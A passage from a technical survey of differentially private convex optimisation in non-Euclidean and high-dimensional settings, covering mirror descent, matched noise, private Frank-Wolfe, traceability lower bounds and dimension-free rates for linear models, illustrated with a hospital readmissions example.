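
This bound covers only the average loss on the sample. The Euclidean methods for reaching the population optimum do not carry over directly, because uniform stability and phased SGD both rely on gradient steps on a smooth loss never pushing two runs apart. Asi, Feldman and colleagues show that mirror steps can push them apart. Suppose a mirror step doubles one score's weight relative to all the others. If that weight is 0.01 in one run and 0.02 in the other, the step moves them to 0.020 and 0.039, so the gap nearly doubles even on a linear loss.

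Phased ERM does not need that property, but it adds noise to the solution of each phase, and noise on the weights is measured in the $\ell_1$ norm. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 1,000 coordinates has Euclidean length about $32\sigma$ and $\ell_1$ length about $800\sigma$. The $\ell_1$ length grows in proportion to $d$, and the privacy term would too.

Asi, Feldman and colleagues therefore kept the phases but ran noisy mirror descent inside each one, so that the noise falls on gradients and never on a finished solution. In phase $i$ the solver approximately minimises

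$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} f(w, z_j) + \frac{1}{\eta_in_i(p-1)}\|w - w_{i-1}\|_p^2, \qquad p = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln d}.$$

The squared $\ell_1$ norm is not strongly convex, but for $p$ between 1 and 2, $\|w\|_p^2/(2(p-1))$ is strongly convex with parameter 1 in the $\ell_p$ norm. In $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions, we can take $p = 1.14$, and the $\ell_1$ norm is then at most 2.4 times the $\ell_p$ norm.

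As in the Euclidean variant of this method, strong convexity keeps each phase's output close to the exact minimiser. The penalty becomes 32 times stronger in each phase. The method thus turns a private solver for strongly convex ERM into one for SCO, and its error is of order

$$LD\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln^3 d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)$$

for every convex loss that is Lipschitz in the $\ell_1$ norm. With $L = D = 1$, the hospital's two terms are 0.0083 and 0.021. The factor $\ln^{3/2}d$, about 18, accounts for most of the privacy term.

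### Noise matched to the norm

Bassily, Guzmán and Nandi (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, replaced the Gaussian noise by noise with the geometry of the dual norm. Their generalised Gaussian mechanism draws a vector $z$ with density proportional to

$$e^{-\|z\|_+^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_+$ is a smooth norm close to the dual norm. Smoothness here means that, for some $\kappa$,

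$$\|x+y\|_+^2 \le \|x\|_+^2 + \langle\nabla\|x\|_+^2, y\rangle + \kappa\|y\|_+^2.$$

The Euclidean norm has $\kappa = 1$. For the dual of $\ell_p$ with $p$ between 1 and 2, $\kappa$ is the smaller of $1/(p-1)$ and $2e\ln d$.

The privacy proof shifts the centre of the density and uses the smoothness inequality to bound the change in the exponent. If changing one record moves the gradient by at most $\Delta$ in the dual norm, then $\sigma^2 = 2\kappa\Delta^2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ gives approximate privacy. The average squared length of the noise in the dual norm is at most $d\sigma^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $d$, because the noise vector's direction and length are independent and both are easy to draw.

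For the $\ell_p$ norms this noise is no shorter than ordinary Gaussian noise. At $p = 1.5$ with 1,000 weights, the guaranteed length of the matched noise is about 45 times $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, while Gaussian noise calibrated to the worst Euclidean sensitivity has an $\ell_3$ length of about 37 in the same units. The matched mechanism's advantage is that it works directly for any norm whose dual is close to a smooth one, including norms whose unit ball is a polytope. Bassily, Guzmán and Nandi used it in a one-pass algorithm for smooth losses. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the algorithm's error is, with high probability, of order $\sqrt{\kappa/n} + \kappa\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ up to logarithms.

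All these bounds need a bounded feasible set. *Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization in (Non)-Euclidean Space Revisited* (Su, Zhao and Wang, 2023) proves an error of order $\kappa^{4/5}(\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n))^{2/5}$ for unconstrained $\ell_p$ problems with $p$ between 1 and 2. At $p = 1.5$ this error is 0.12 for the hospital, about twenty times the error on a bounded set.

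### One random draw in any norm

Mirror descent and matched noise both protect gradients. *Private Convex Optimization in General Norms* extends the regularised exponential mechanism instead. It draws $w$ with density proportional to

$$e^{-k(\hat F(w) + \mu r(w))},$$

where $r$ is strongly convex with parameter 1 in the chosen norm. Let $\Theta$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $r$ on $W$. The privacy guarantee has the same form as in the Euclidean case, with a shift of $\frac{2L}{n}\sqrt{k/\mu}$ between the two normal distributions. (The published proof has $L$ in place of $2L$, but replacing a record can change the slope of the average loss by $2L/n$. The figures below use $2L$.)

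The Euclidean proof used an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussians. The general proof reduces the problem to one dimension, so it does not need such an inequality for every norm. If the pair of distributions that is easiest to tell apart were spread over a region of two or more dimensions, a suitable hyperplane would cut the region in two, and at least one half would give a pair just as easy to tell apart. The worst case therefore lies on a line segment, where every norm is a constant multiple of Euclidean length. Changing the norm multiplies the Lipschitz constant by that factor and the strong convexity parameter by its square. The shift depends only on the Lipschitz constant divided by the square root of the strong convexity parameter, which is unchanged, so the Euclidean theorem applies.

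The excess empirical risk is at most $d/k + \mu\Theta$, and the best choices of $k$ and $\mu$ make it

$$\frac{2L}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2d\Theta}{\rho}}.$$

On the simplex, negative entropy has $\Theta = \ln d$, which gives an empirical bound of 0.018 in the hospital example, compared with 0.15 for the Euclidean version of the mechanism. The same calculation as in the Euclidean case adds $4L^2/(\mu n)$ for the population and gives a bound of 0.038, compared with 0.32 for the Euclidean version. Without the privacy term, the 0.038 would fall to 0.033, so privacy adds little to the guaranteed error here.

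For $p$ between 1 and 2, the regulariser $\|w\|_p^2/(2(p-1))$ gives a privacy term of order

$$LD\,\frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n\sqrt{p-1}}.$$

For any fixed $p$, this was the first upper bound to match the lower bounds without extra logarithms. At $p = 1$, the exponent $1 + 1/\ln d$ again replaces 1, which leaves a factor of $\sqrt{\ln d}$ in the bound.

The mechanism also covers matrices measured by Schatten norms, which are $\ell_p$ norms of the singular values. Optimisers use the Schatten-1 norm to favour low-rank matrices, for example when filling in missing entries. The privacy term still depends on the total number of entries, but the logarithm depends only on the shorter side. If the 1,000 weights form a 50 by 20 matrix, the logarithm falls from $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ to $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

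The first sampling methods converted the problem to Euclidean terms, which multiplied the number of loss evaluations by $d^{2/p-1}$. For $d = 1{,}000$, this factor is 10 at $p = 1.5$ and 1,000 at $p = 1$. In *Algorithmic Aspects of the Log-Laplace Transform and a Non-Euclidean Proximal Sampler*, Gopi, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a sampler that works directly in the original norm. From a good starting distribution, it needs about as many evaluations as the Euclidean sampler.

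### Rates for every norm

The table lists the terms of the excess population risk for convex Lipschitz losses under approximate privacy, in units of $LD$, with $L$ and $D$ measured in each row's norm. The formulas omit constants and the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, but the last column includes that factor.

| Norm | Sampling term | Privacy term achieved | Privacy term known to be necessary | Hospital |
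|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln d}{n}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt{d\ln d}}{\varepsilon n}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0083 + 0.0031 |
| $1 < p < 2$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{(p-1)n}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt{p-1}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0045 + 0.0017 at $p = 1.5$ |
| $p = 2$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0032 + 0.0012 |
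| $2 < p < \infty$ | $\dfrac{d^{1/2-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$ | $\dfrac{d^{1-1/p}}{\varepsilon n}$ | $\min\left\{\dfrac{d^{1-1/p}}{\varepsilon n}, \left(\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2}\right)^{1/p}\right\}$ | 0.018 + 0.0066 at $p = 4$ |
| $p = \infty$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac dn}$ | $\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon n}$ | none beyond the sampling term | 0.1 + 0.037 |

The loss $\|w - z\|_1$, which Liu and Lu used with records $z$ of zeros and ones, explains the lower bound $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ in the first three rows. Its gradient entries are $\pm1$, so its Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_p$ norm is $L = d^{1-1/p}$. The cube of possible answers has $\ell_p$ diameter $D = d^{1/p}$, so $LD = d$ for every $p$. A private algorithm has an error of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ in an average coordinate, and summing over the $d$ coordinates gives a total of order $LD\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$.

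This loss is not smooth, which matters at $p = 1$. For smooth losses over the $\ell_1$ ball the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears, as the next section explains, but it remains for larger $p$. Bassily, Guzmán and Nandi proved a lower bound of order $(p-1)\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ for $p$ between 1 and 2, up to logarithms, even when the loss is smooth. At $p = 1.5$ this is half the Euclidean bound, so the dependence on dimension changes abruptly near $p = 1$.

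For $p$ above 2, matched noise doesn't help, because the constant $\kappa$ of the dual norm grows like $d^{1-2/p}$. The best known algorithms convert the problem to Euclidean terms and run a standard method, such as phased SGD for smooth losses or the algorithm of Kulkarni and colleagues for nonsmooth ones. At $p = \infty$ this is nearly optimal when $\varepsilon$ is of order 1. Even without privacy the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so no algorithm can learn anything useful once $d$ exceeds $n$. When $d$ is at most $n$, the privacy term $d/(\varepsilon n)$ is no larger than the sampling term $\sqrt{d/n}$.

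### Sparse records and the gap above 2

For $p$ between 2 and infinity, the privacy terms in the table match when $d \le \varepsilon n$, so the open cases all have $d > \varepsilon n$. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) proved the best known lower bound for those cases in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

The fingerprinting argument for the Euclidean norm uses records in which every entry is informative. For large $p$ the hardest records are sparse. Voitovych and colleagues draw records with exactly $k$ non-zero entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, in random positions. The overall average of coordinate $j$ is $\mu_j$, which they draw at random from a distribution with a parameter $\beta$. The score of a record is its inner product with the output $w$, after subtracting the expected values and ignoring the coordinates where the record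 has a zero. Their sparse fingerprinting lemma states that for any algorithm

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{score}_i = \frac{2\beta d}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\langle\mu, w\rangle.$$

With $k = d$ and $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary lemma. The new factor $d/k$ appears because only a fraction $k/d$ of the records carry information about a given coordinate, so an accurate output must depend more strongly on each of those records.

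To reach an excess risk of $\alpha$, the best choice of $k$ is about $(6\alpha)^pd$, or 1 if that is smaller. After rescaling so that a fresh record's score has a typical size of about 1, the average score of a training record is at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt d}{n(6\alpha)^{p/2}},\ \frac{d^{1-1/p}}{n\alpha}\right\}.$$

Privacy limits this average to order $\varepsilon$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound in the table.

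With a million weights, 100,000 records, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p = 4$, and ignoring constants and factors of $\ln(1/\delta)$, the best error without privacy is 0.056. Earlier lower bounds for private algorithms were no higher than that, so they left open whether privacy increases the error here. The new lower bound is 0.1, while the best known algorithm has a privacy term of 0.32. Voitovych and colleagues conjecture that their new bound is tight, which would mean a better algorithm exists. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries* (2026) listed improving the private upper and lower bounds as future work.

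### What an accurate learner gives away

A lower bound on private error does not determine how much an algorithm leaks if it gives up privacy to be more accurate, and the leak might be very small. Voitovych and colleagues measure the leak by traceability. An algorithm is traceable for $m$ records if some test, given only the output and one record, identifies on average $m$ of the training records and flags a fresh record with probability at most $\xi$.

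If the average rescaled score is $T$, a threshold on the score identifies about $n^2T^2/(n + d)$ training records. For $p$ between 1 and 2, $T$ is at least of order $\sqrt d/(n\alpha)$, so when $d$ exceeds $n$ the threshold identifies about $1/\alpha^2$ records. For $p$ above 1, any algorithm needs about that many records to reach error $\alpha$, so an algorithm that reaches it with close to the minimum reveals a constant fraction of its data.

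The theorem applies when $\alpha$ lies between $1/\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt{d/\ln(1/\xi)}/n$, up to constants. With 100,000 patients and 1,000 weights there is no such $\alpha$, because privacy adds little to the sampling error. With ten million weights and $\xi = 10^{-6}$, the range is 0.0032 to 0.0085. For $\alpha$ in this range, there is a problem on which every accurate learner exposes a large share of its records. The optimal private error for $\varepsilon = 1$ has a privacy term of 0.12, and at errors of that order private algorithms can hide every record. The gap between 0.0085 and 0.12 comes from logarithmic factors in $\xi$ and $\delta$, and the theorem does not cover errors in that gap at this $\xi$.

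At $p = 1$, learning can require about $\ln d/\alpha^2$ records, but the obvious hard problem can be solved without exposing any of them. In that problem, the loss is linear over the $\ell_1$ ball and only one coordinate has a non-zero mean. Minimising the average loss returns a corner of the ball, and with enough data this corner also minimises the population loss. The ball has only $2d$ corners, too few for the choice of corner to reveal who was in the sample. Voitovych and colleagues remove the corners by intersecting the ball with a small cube, so a good answer has to spread its weight over many coordinates. A tracing attack can then identify order $\ln d/\alpha^2$ training records from the output of any learner whose error is below the private optimum by a factor of about $d^{0.01}$, up to logarithms.

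This divide is a feature of convex optimisation. Voitovych and colleagues show that in classification with finite VC dimension $d$ (a measure of how many patterns the classifiers can fit), no test can trace more than order $d\ln^2 n$ records. Cut-off rules on a single number have $d = 1$, so an accurate learner need not expose more than order $\ln^2 n$ records, even though no differentially private algorithm can learn these rules over an infinite range.

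Tracing a record means confirming that it was in the data, which is easier than reconstructing it. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier Euclidean version of the result, and gives a mechanism that satisfies the conditions of that theorem yet provably prevents an attacker from extracting records. For the hospital, however, confirming that a patient's record was in a readmissions dataset would already disclose medical information.

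*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that for any algorithm and any data distribution, one can build an alternative model that performs about as well on new data and from which the training records cannot be traced. This is consistent with the traceability theorem because that theorem lets the distribution depend on the learner. An alternative built for one distribution must either expose training records or be inaccurate on some other distribution.

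## Problems where the dimension almost drops out

On a Euclidean ball, the privacy term under approximate privacy grows like $\sqrt d$, and no algorithm can avoid that. Most of this growth disappears in two common kinds of problem. The first has a smooth loss and a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, as in LASSO, a form of linear regression that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. The second is a generalised linear model with no limit on the weights.

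### Moving towards a corner

Suppose the hospital fits the squared loss $\frac12(\langle w, x\rangle - y)^2$ to its 1,000 risk scores. It allows negative weights as long as the absolute weights sum to at most one half. This feasible set is an $\ell_1$ ball with $\ell_1$ diameter $D = 1$, and $L$ now bounds the largest gradient entry. The ball has $2d = 2{,}000$ corners, each with weight $\frac12$ or $-\frac12$ on one score and zero on the rest.

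The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current point. A linear function on such a set always has a minimiser at a corner, so the algorithm finds the best corner $v_t$ and moves part of the way towards it:

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \text{ a corner}} \langle\nabla\hat F(w_t), v\rangle, \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)w_t + \eta_t v_t.$$

The best corner lies on the axis where the gradient entry is largest in absolute value. The iterate stays in the ball, and after $T$ steps from zero it has at most $T$ non-zero weights.

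The algorithm uses the data only to choose the corner. Talwar and colleagues made that choice private by adding Laplace noise to each inner product $\langle\nabla\hat F(w_t), v\rangle$ and taking the corner with the lowest result. The exponential mechanism does the same job and is simpler to analyse. Replacing one record changes each inner product by at most $LD/n$, so a choice with privacy parameter $\varepsilon_0$ costs on average at most

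$$\xi = \frac{2LD\ln(2d)}{\varepsilon_0 n}.$$

The error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, here only 2,000, whereas a single draw from all of $W$ has an error proportional to $d$.

If the loss is $\beta$-smooth in the $\ell_1$ norm, the linear approximation is off by at most $\beta\eta_t^2D^2/2$ in one step. The excess risk $h_t$ therefore satisfies

$$h_{t+1} \le (1-\eta_t)h_t + \eta_t\xi + \tfrac12\beta\eta_t^2D^2,$$

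and with $\eta_t = 2/(t+2)$ this gives $h_T \le 2\beta D^2/(T+2) + \xi$. (The paper prints a fixed step of $1/(T+2)$, which would leave more than a third of the weight on the starting point.) Splitting a zCDP budget $\rho$ over $T$ steps allows $\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{2\rho/T}$, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{2\beta D^2}{T+2} + \frac{LD\ln(2d)}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\rho}}.$$

As the number of steps $T$ grows, the optimisation error falls like $1/T$ and the privacy error rises like $\sqrt T$. The best $T$ is of order $(\varepsilon n)^{2/3}$, which gives an excess empirical risk of order $(\varepsilon n)^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. With $L = D = \beta = 1$, the hospital would take about 290 steps and the bound is 0.021, compared with about 0.033 for the mirror descent bound rescaled to the same diameter.

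Earlier algorithms for this setting had weaker rates or needed stronger assumptions. In 2014 Jain and Thakurta treated the optimal weights on the simplex as probabilities, drew coordinates at random from them and released the average of the draws, with an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. Other work reached order $1/n$, up to logarithms, which is better than the Frank-Wolfe rate, but assumed restricted strong convexity and mutual incoherence. These conditions roughly require that the relevant features are not too correlated with each other or with the rest, and Talwar and colleagues point out that real data may not satisfy them.

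### Why smoothness helps here

Smoothness does not improve the Euclidean rate, because the hard loss there is already linear. A linear loss is easy on the $\ell_1$ ball because one of the ball's $2d$ corners minimises it, and a single private selection finds a good corner with an error of order $\ln d/(\varepsilon n)$, or 0.00007 for the hospital. The Euclidean ball has no corners, and its number of well-separated extreme points is exponential in $d$, so the logarithm of that number is of order $d$.

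For a smooth loss on the $\ell_1$ ball, the Frank-Wolfe analysis proves that a solution with few non-zero weights is always nearly optimal, and a private algorithm needs to choose only those few. The hard losses must therefore be non-smooth. An example is $\|w - z\|_1$ with every entry of $z$ equal to $\pm D/d$. Its minimiser is $z$, and a solution with $T$ non-zero weights can improve on $w = 0$ in only $T$ of the $d$ coordinates.

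For linear regression in dimension $d$, if no entry of $x$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, the $\ell_1$ smoothness constant of the squared loss is at most 1 regardless of $d$, while the Euclidean one can be as large as $d$.

### The matching lower bound

Talwar and colleagues also proved that the exponent $2/3$ is the best possible for LASSO. Their hard dataset has $m$ informative records with label 1, whose features come from a fingerprinting code with $d$ columns, where $d$ is $m^2$ up to logarithmic factors. These records all agree in almost every column. The dataset also has $k$ padding records with label 0, where $k$ is about $md/1000$. The columns of their feature matrix are orthogonal sign vectors, so the total squared error of $w$ on these records is exactly $k\|w\|_2^2$.

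The padding penalises Euclidean length. Among vectors with a fixed $\ell_1$ norm, evenly spread ones are shortest in Euclidean length, so an accurate solution has to use nearly all the columns. It must also match the sign of the informative records in at least three quarters of the columns where those records agree, which the fingerprinting code makes impossible for a private algorithm. The total excess loss is therefore of order $m$. The dataset has order $m^3$ records, so the average excess loss is of order $1/m^2$, or $n^{-2/3}$.

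With fewer columns, the dataset needs less padding, and records of all zeros can fill the remaining places. The excess loss is then of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$. Asi, Feldman and colleagues proved the general bound for smooth losses with $\beta$ up to $L/D$:

$$LD\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{(\varepsilon n)^{2/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}\right\},$$

up to logarithms. The two terms cross at $d = (\varepsilon n)^{2/3}$, about 2,150 for 100,000 patients. With 1,000 scores the hospital is below that point, where noisy mirror descent already has the optimal rate. Smoothness starts to improve the rate only with several thousand scores.

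### One pass with a tree of gradients

Private Frank-Wolfe computes the gradient of every record at every step, which takes about $n^{5/3}$ gradients in total. *SoK* (2024), a review of private linear models for high-dimensional data, reports that the method attracted follow-up work because its error bound needs few assumptions. It also reports that the full gradients can waste privacy budget, and compares the stochastic versions. Private Frank-Wolfe's guarantee covers only the sample, and for general losses the usual way of extending it to the population can add a $\sqrt{d/n}$ term to the error.

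Using a fresh batch of records at each step solves both problems, but small batches give noisy gradients. Non-private Frank-Wolfe with fresh batches has a population error of order $n^{-1/3}$, about 0.02 for the hospital. Asi, Feldman and colleagues instead reused each batch over several steps, with a binary tree to decide how often. The algorithm runs in phases. Phase $t$ takes $2^t$ Frank-Wolfe steps, which form the leaves of a tree of depth $t$:

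1. The root takes $b$ fresh records and estimates the gradient at the current point.
2. A left child copies its parent's estimate.
3. A right child at depth $j$ takes $b/2^j$ fresh records, computes how much their average gradient has changed between its parent's point and its own, and adds the change to its parent's estimate.
4. Each leaf uses its estimate to choose a corner privately and takes one step.

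Smaller batches are enough deeper in the tree because the points there are close together. Between a parent and its right child at depth $j$, the point moves at most about $4D/2^j$, so smoothness limits the change in each gradient to about $4\beta D/2^j$. Averaging these small changes over $b/2^j$ records adds little variance, and the total error along a path from root to leaf is of order $\sqrt{\ln d/b}$ in the largest entry. Each level of each tree uses about $b/2$ records. With $b$ of order $n/\ln^2 n$, the algorithm therefore reads each record at most once.

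The tree also equalises the privacy loss across depths. A record at depth $j$ belongs to a batch $2^j$ times smaller than the root's, so it has $2^j$ times as much influence on each estimate, but it affects only the $2^{t-j}$ leaves below its vertex. Under pure privacy these two factors multiply to $2^t$ at every depth, and the privacy term is of order $\sqrt{\ln d/(\varepsilon n)}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the same order as the sampling term.

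Under approximate privacy, advanced composition replaces $2^{t-j}$ by its square root, which leaves the deep records with too much influence. The algorithm assigns records to the $2^j$ vertices at random, however, and an observer does not know which vertex holds a given patient. This uncertainty divides the privacy loss by about $2^{j/2}$. The total is $2^{t/2}$ at every depth, and the excess population risk becomes

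$$LD\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}} + \left(\frac{\ln d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2/3}\right)$$

up to logarithms, when $\beta$ is of order $L/D$. For the hospital the terms are 0.0083 and 0.0017. At 1,000 scores, privacy matters less than sampling as long as $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.09. With a million scores the terms are 0.012 and 0.0027.

The theorem limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.71 for the hospital, and an algorithm that meets this guarantee also meets the one for $\varepsilon = 1$. With logarithms included, the bound is about 0.19 for sampling and 0.34 for privacy, together more than half of what a fixed guess achieves. At this sample size, the result describes how errors scale but gives no useful guarantee.

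A concurrent one-pass method by Bassily, Guzmán and Nandi starts with a large batch and then uses one record per step. Its error is of order $\ln d/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, which is 0.022 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 0.22, compared with 0.0078 for the tree method's privacy term.

### When the records are short as well

These $\ell_1$ rates allow every entry of a record to be as large as 1. If instead each whole record has Euclidean length at most 1, as in the hospital's original logistic regression, an $\ell_1$ ball of weights gives a much smaller error. Talwar and colleagues replaced $\sqrt d$ by the Gaussian width of the feasible set,

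$$G_W = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{w\in W}\langle b, w\rangle,$$

where $b$ has independent standard normal entries. Objective perturbation shows where this quantity comes from. Its excess penalised loss is at most $\frac1n\langle b, w_\lambda - \hat w\rangle$, where $b$ is now the random tilt, $\hat w$ the released weights and $w_\lambda$ the minimiser without the tilt. The average of this inner product is at most twice the width times the standard deviation of the tilt.

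For a Euclidean ball of radius one half in 1,000 dimensions, the width is about 16. For the $\ell_1$ ball of the same radius, it is about 1.7, because only the largest entry of $b$ matters. The privacy error is therefore about nine times smaller for the $\ell_1$ ball, and it grows only like $\sqrt{\ln d}$ as the hospital adds measurements.

### Noise that no prediction can see

Noise at right angles to a record $x$ does not change the prediction $\langle w, x\rangle$ of a generalised linear model, and in high dimensions almost all random noise is nearly at right angles to any given record.

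Jain and Thakurta's *(Near) Dimension Independent Risk Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (2014) uses this to tighten the analysis of output perturbation. It assumes records of bounded Euclidean length, a quadratic penalty and, most importantly, no constraint on the weights. If the noise $b$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, then $\langle b, x\rangle$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$. The supplement, *Dimension Independent Risk Bounds for Private Learning* (2014), uses this fact to bound the loss on each record. With $\|x\| \le 1$, the noise raises the expected loss by at most $L\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, compared with about $L\sigma\sqrt d$ in the general analysis.

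If the best weights have length one half, balancing this smaller term against the penalty bounds the hospital's excess empirical risk by 0.0065, compared with 0.041 from the general analysis. Adding the stability term gives a bound of 0.0073 on the excess population risk. Neither the 0.0065 nor the 0.0073 bound depends on how many measurements each patient has.

The model predicts well, but its weights can still be far from the true ones. With a million measurements, the noise vector in this calculation has a length of about 3.7, seven times that of the best weights, so the individual weights are too noisy to interpret.

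The Gaussian shape of the noise matters because the noise for pure privacy has length about $d\Delta/\varepsilon$ for sensitivity $\Delta$, so its component along a given record is still about $\sqrt d\,\Delta/\varepsilon$. Jain and Thakurta found in experiments that the test error of the 2011 methods, which use this noise, grew with the dimension, while their method stayed accurate on high-dimensional data.

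### Counting only the directions in the data

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound in terms of the rank $r$ of the data, which is the number of independent directions that the records span. The rank is never more than $n$ or $d$. If the hospital's 1,000 measurements are all linear combinations of 50 basic tests, the rank is at most 50.

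Their algorithm is ordinary noisy gradient descent started at zero, without projection. Each record's gradient is a multiple of $x$, so every gradient lies in the span of the data. The proof follows the distance to the minimiser only within that span, where the noise has an average squared length of $r\sigma^2$ instead of $d\sigma^2$. Noise outside the span accumulates over the steps, but it does not affect the gradients or the loss. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the excess empirical risk is of order

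$$\frac{L\|w^*\|\sqrt{r\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n},$$

where $w^*$ is the minimiser. With a rank of 50 instead of 1,000, the error falls by a factor of about 4.5.

The proof fails if the algorithm must keep its weights inside a ball. The accumulated noise would use up the allowed norm, and projecting back onto the ball would shrink the useful part of the weights along with the noise.

The linear loss $-\langle w, x\rangle$ on a ball is a generalised linear model, and it gives the $\sqrt d$ lower bound. With a million weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, the hard dataset from the fingerprinting argument has only about 500 informative records, so its rank is about 500. The error still grows with $\sqrt d$ because the weights must stay in the ball. Suppose the mean of the data has length 0.0034. In a million dimensions the privacy noise has length 0.11, so after the noisy mean is rescaled to fit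 the ball, only about 3% of its length points along the true mean. Making the vector thirty times longer would recover the rest, but it would then lie outside the ball.

This lower bound does not carry over to the unconstrained case. Song and colleagues note that adding a regulariser would give the linear loss a minimum there but make it non-Lipschitz, and the Lipschitz extension that Liu and Lu used is not a generalised linear loss.

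Song and colleagues proved a separate lower bound for the unconstrained case with the loss $|\langle w, x\rangle - y|$. Each $x$ selects one column of a fingerprinting code or none, and $y$ is that person's bit in the column. A small loss requires accurate column averages, so the error is at least of order $\|w^*\|\sqrt r/(\varepsilon n)$. This matches their upper bound up to a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

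### Rates that need neither rank nor dimension

The rank bound is weak when there are more measurements than patients and the rank is close to $n$. Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited*, combined it with the dimension-free argument. For Lipschitz losses they showed that the optimal excess population risk, up to logarithms, is

$$L\|w^*\|\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n}},\ \frac{\sqrt r}{\varepsilon n}\right\}\right).$$

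At $\varepsilon = 1$ the privacy term is no larger than the sampling term in any dimension. Jain and Thakurta's rate was $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ because their penalty did not depend on $\varepsilon$. Increasing the penalty as $\varepsilon$ decreases improves the rate to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$.

Arora and colleagues also reached these rates by random projection. They multiply every record by a random matrix $\Phi$ that maps it to $k$ dimensions and train a private model $u$ on the short records inside a ball. They then release $\Phi^\top u$, which makes the same predictions on the original records as $u$ makes on the short ones. The projection changes each prediction of the best model by about $\|w^*\|/\sqrt k$, and private training adds an error of about $\sqrt k/(\varepsilon n)$. For a Lipschitz loss, these two errors are equal at $k = \varepsilon n$, which gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon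 n}$.

For a smooth loss, the prediction errors from the projection average out to first order, so the projection adds only about $1/k$ to the risk. Balancing this against the privacy error gives $k = (\varepsilon n)^{2/3}$, and the privacy term falls to $(\varepsilon n)^{-2/3}$. This covers the squared loss, which has no finite Lipschitz constant over all weights. The gradient of a smooth non-negative loss is at most a constant times the square root of the loss, so inside a ball of radius $B$ it grows at most linearly with $B$. Training inside the ball bounds the sensitivity, but the released weights must be free to leave it. When the best weights $w^*$ are large, the upper bound grows like $\|w^*\|^2$ and the lower bound only like $\|w^*\|^{4/3}$, so the correct dependence on $\|w^*\|$ is still open.

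The table compares privacy terms for 100,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, omitting constant factors and factors that depend on $\delta$. $L$ and $D$, or $\|w^*\|$ in the unconstrained cases, equal 1 in each row's norm. For a million weights, the rank is at its maximum of 100,000.

| Problem | Privacy term | $d = 1{,}000$ | $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball, any convex loss | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
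| Linear model, no constraint | $\min\left\{\dfrac{\sqrt r}{\varepsilon n}, \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n}}\right\}$ | 0.0003 | 0.0032 |
| Linear model, no constraint, smooth | $\min\left\{\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}, \dfrac{1}{(\varepsilon n)^{2/3}}\right\}$ | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| $\ell_1$ ball, any convex loss | $\dfrac{\sqrt{d\ln d}}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0008 | 0.037 |
| $\ell_1$ ball, smooth loss | $\min\left\{\dfrac{\sqrt{d\ln d}}{\varepsilon n}, \left(\dfrac{\ln d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$ | 0.0008 | 0.0027 |

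In practice $\|w^*\|$ is unknown in advance, and a bad guess makes the penalty too large or too small for the noise. Arora and colleagues train a model for each guess in a grid and choose among them using a private estimate of each model's loss. For logistic regression, $\|w^*\|$ can be infinite, which happens when some weighted sum of the measurements separates the two groups of patients perfectly. The output perturbation bound still holds relative to any fixed weight vector $w$, with $\|w\|$ in place of $\|w^*\|$.

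### Clipping in a linear model

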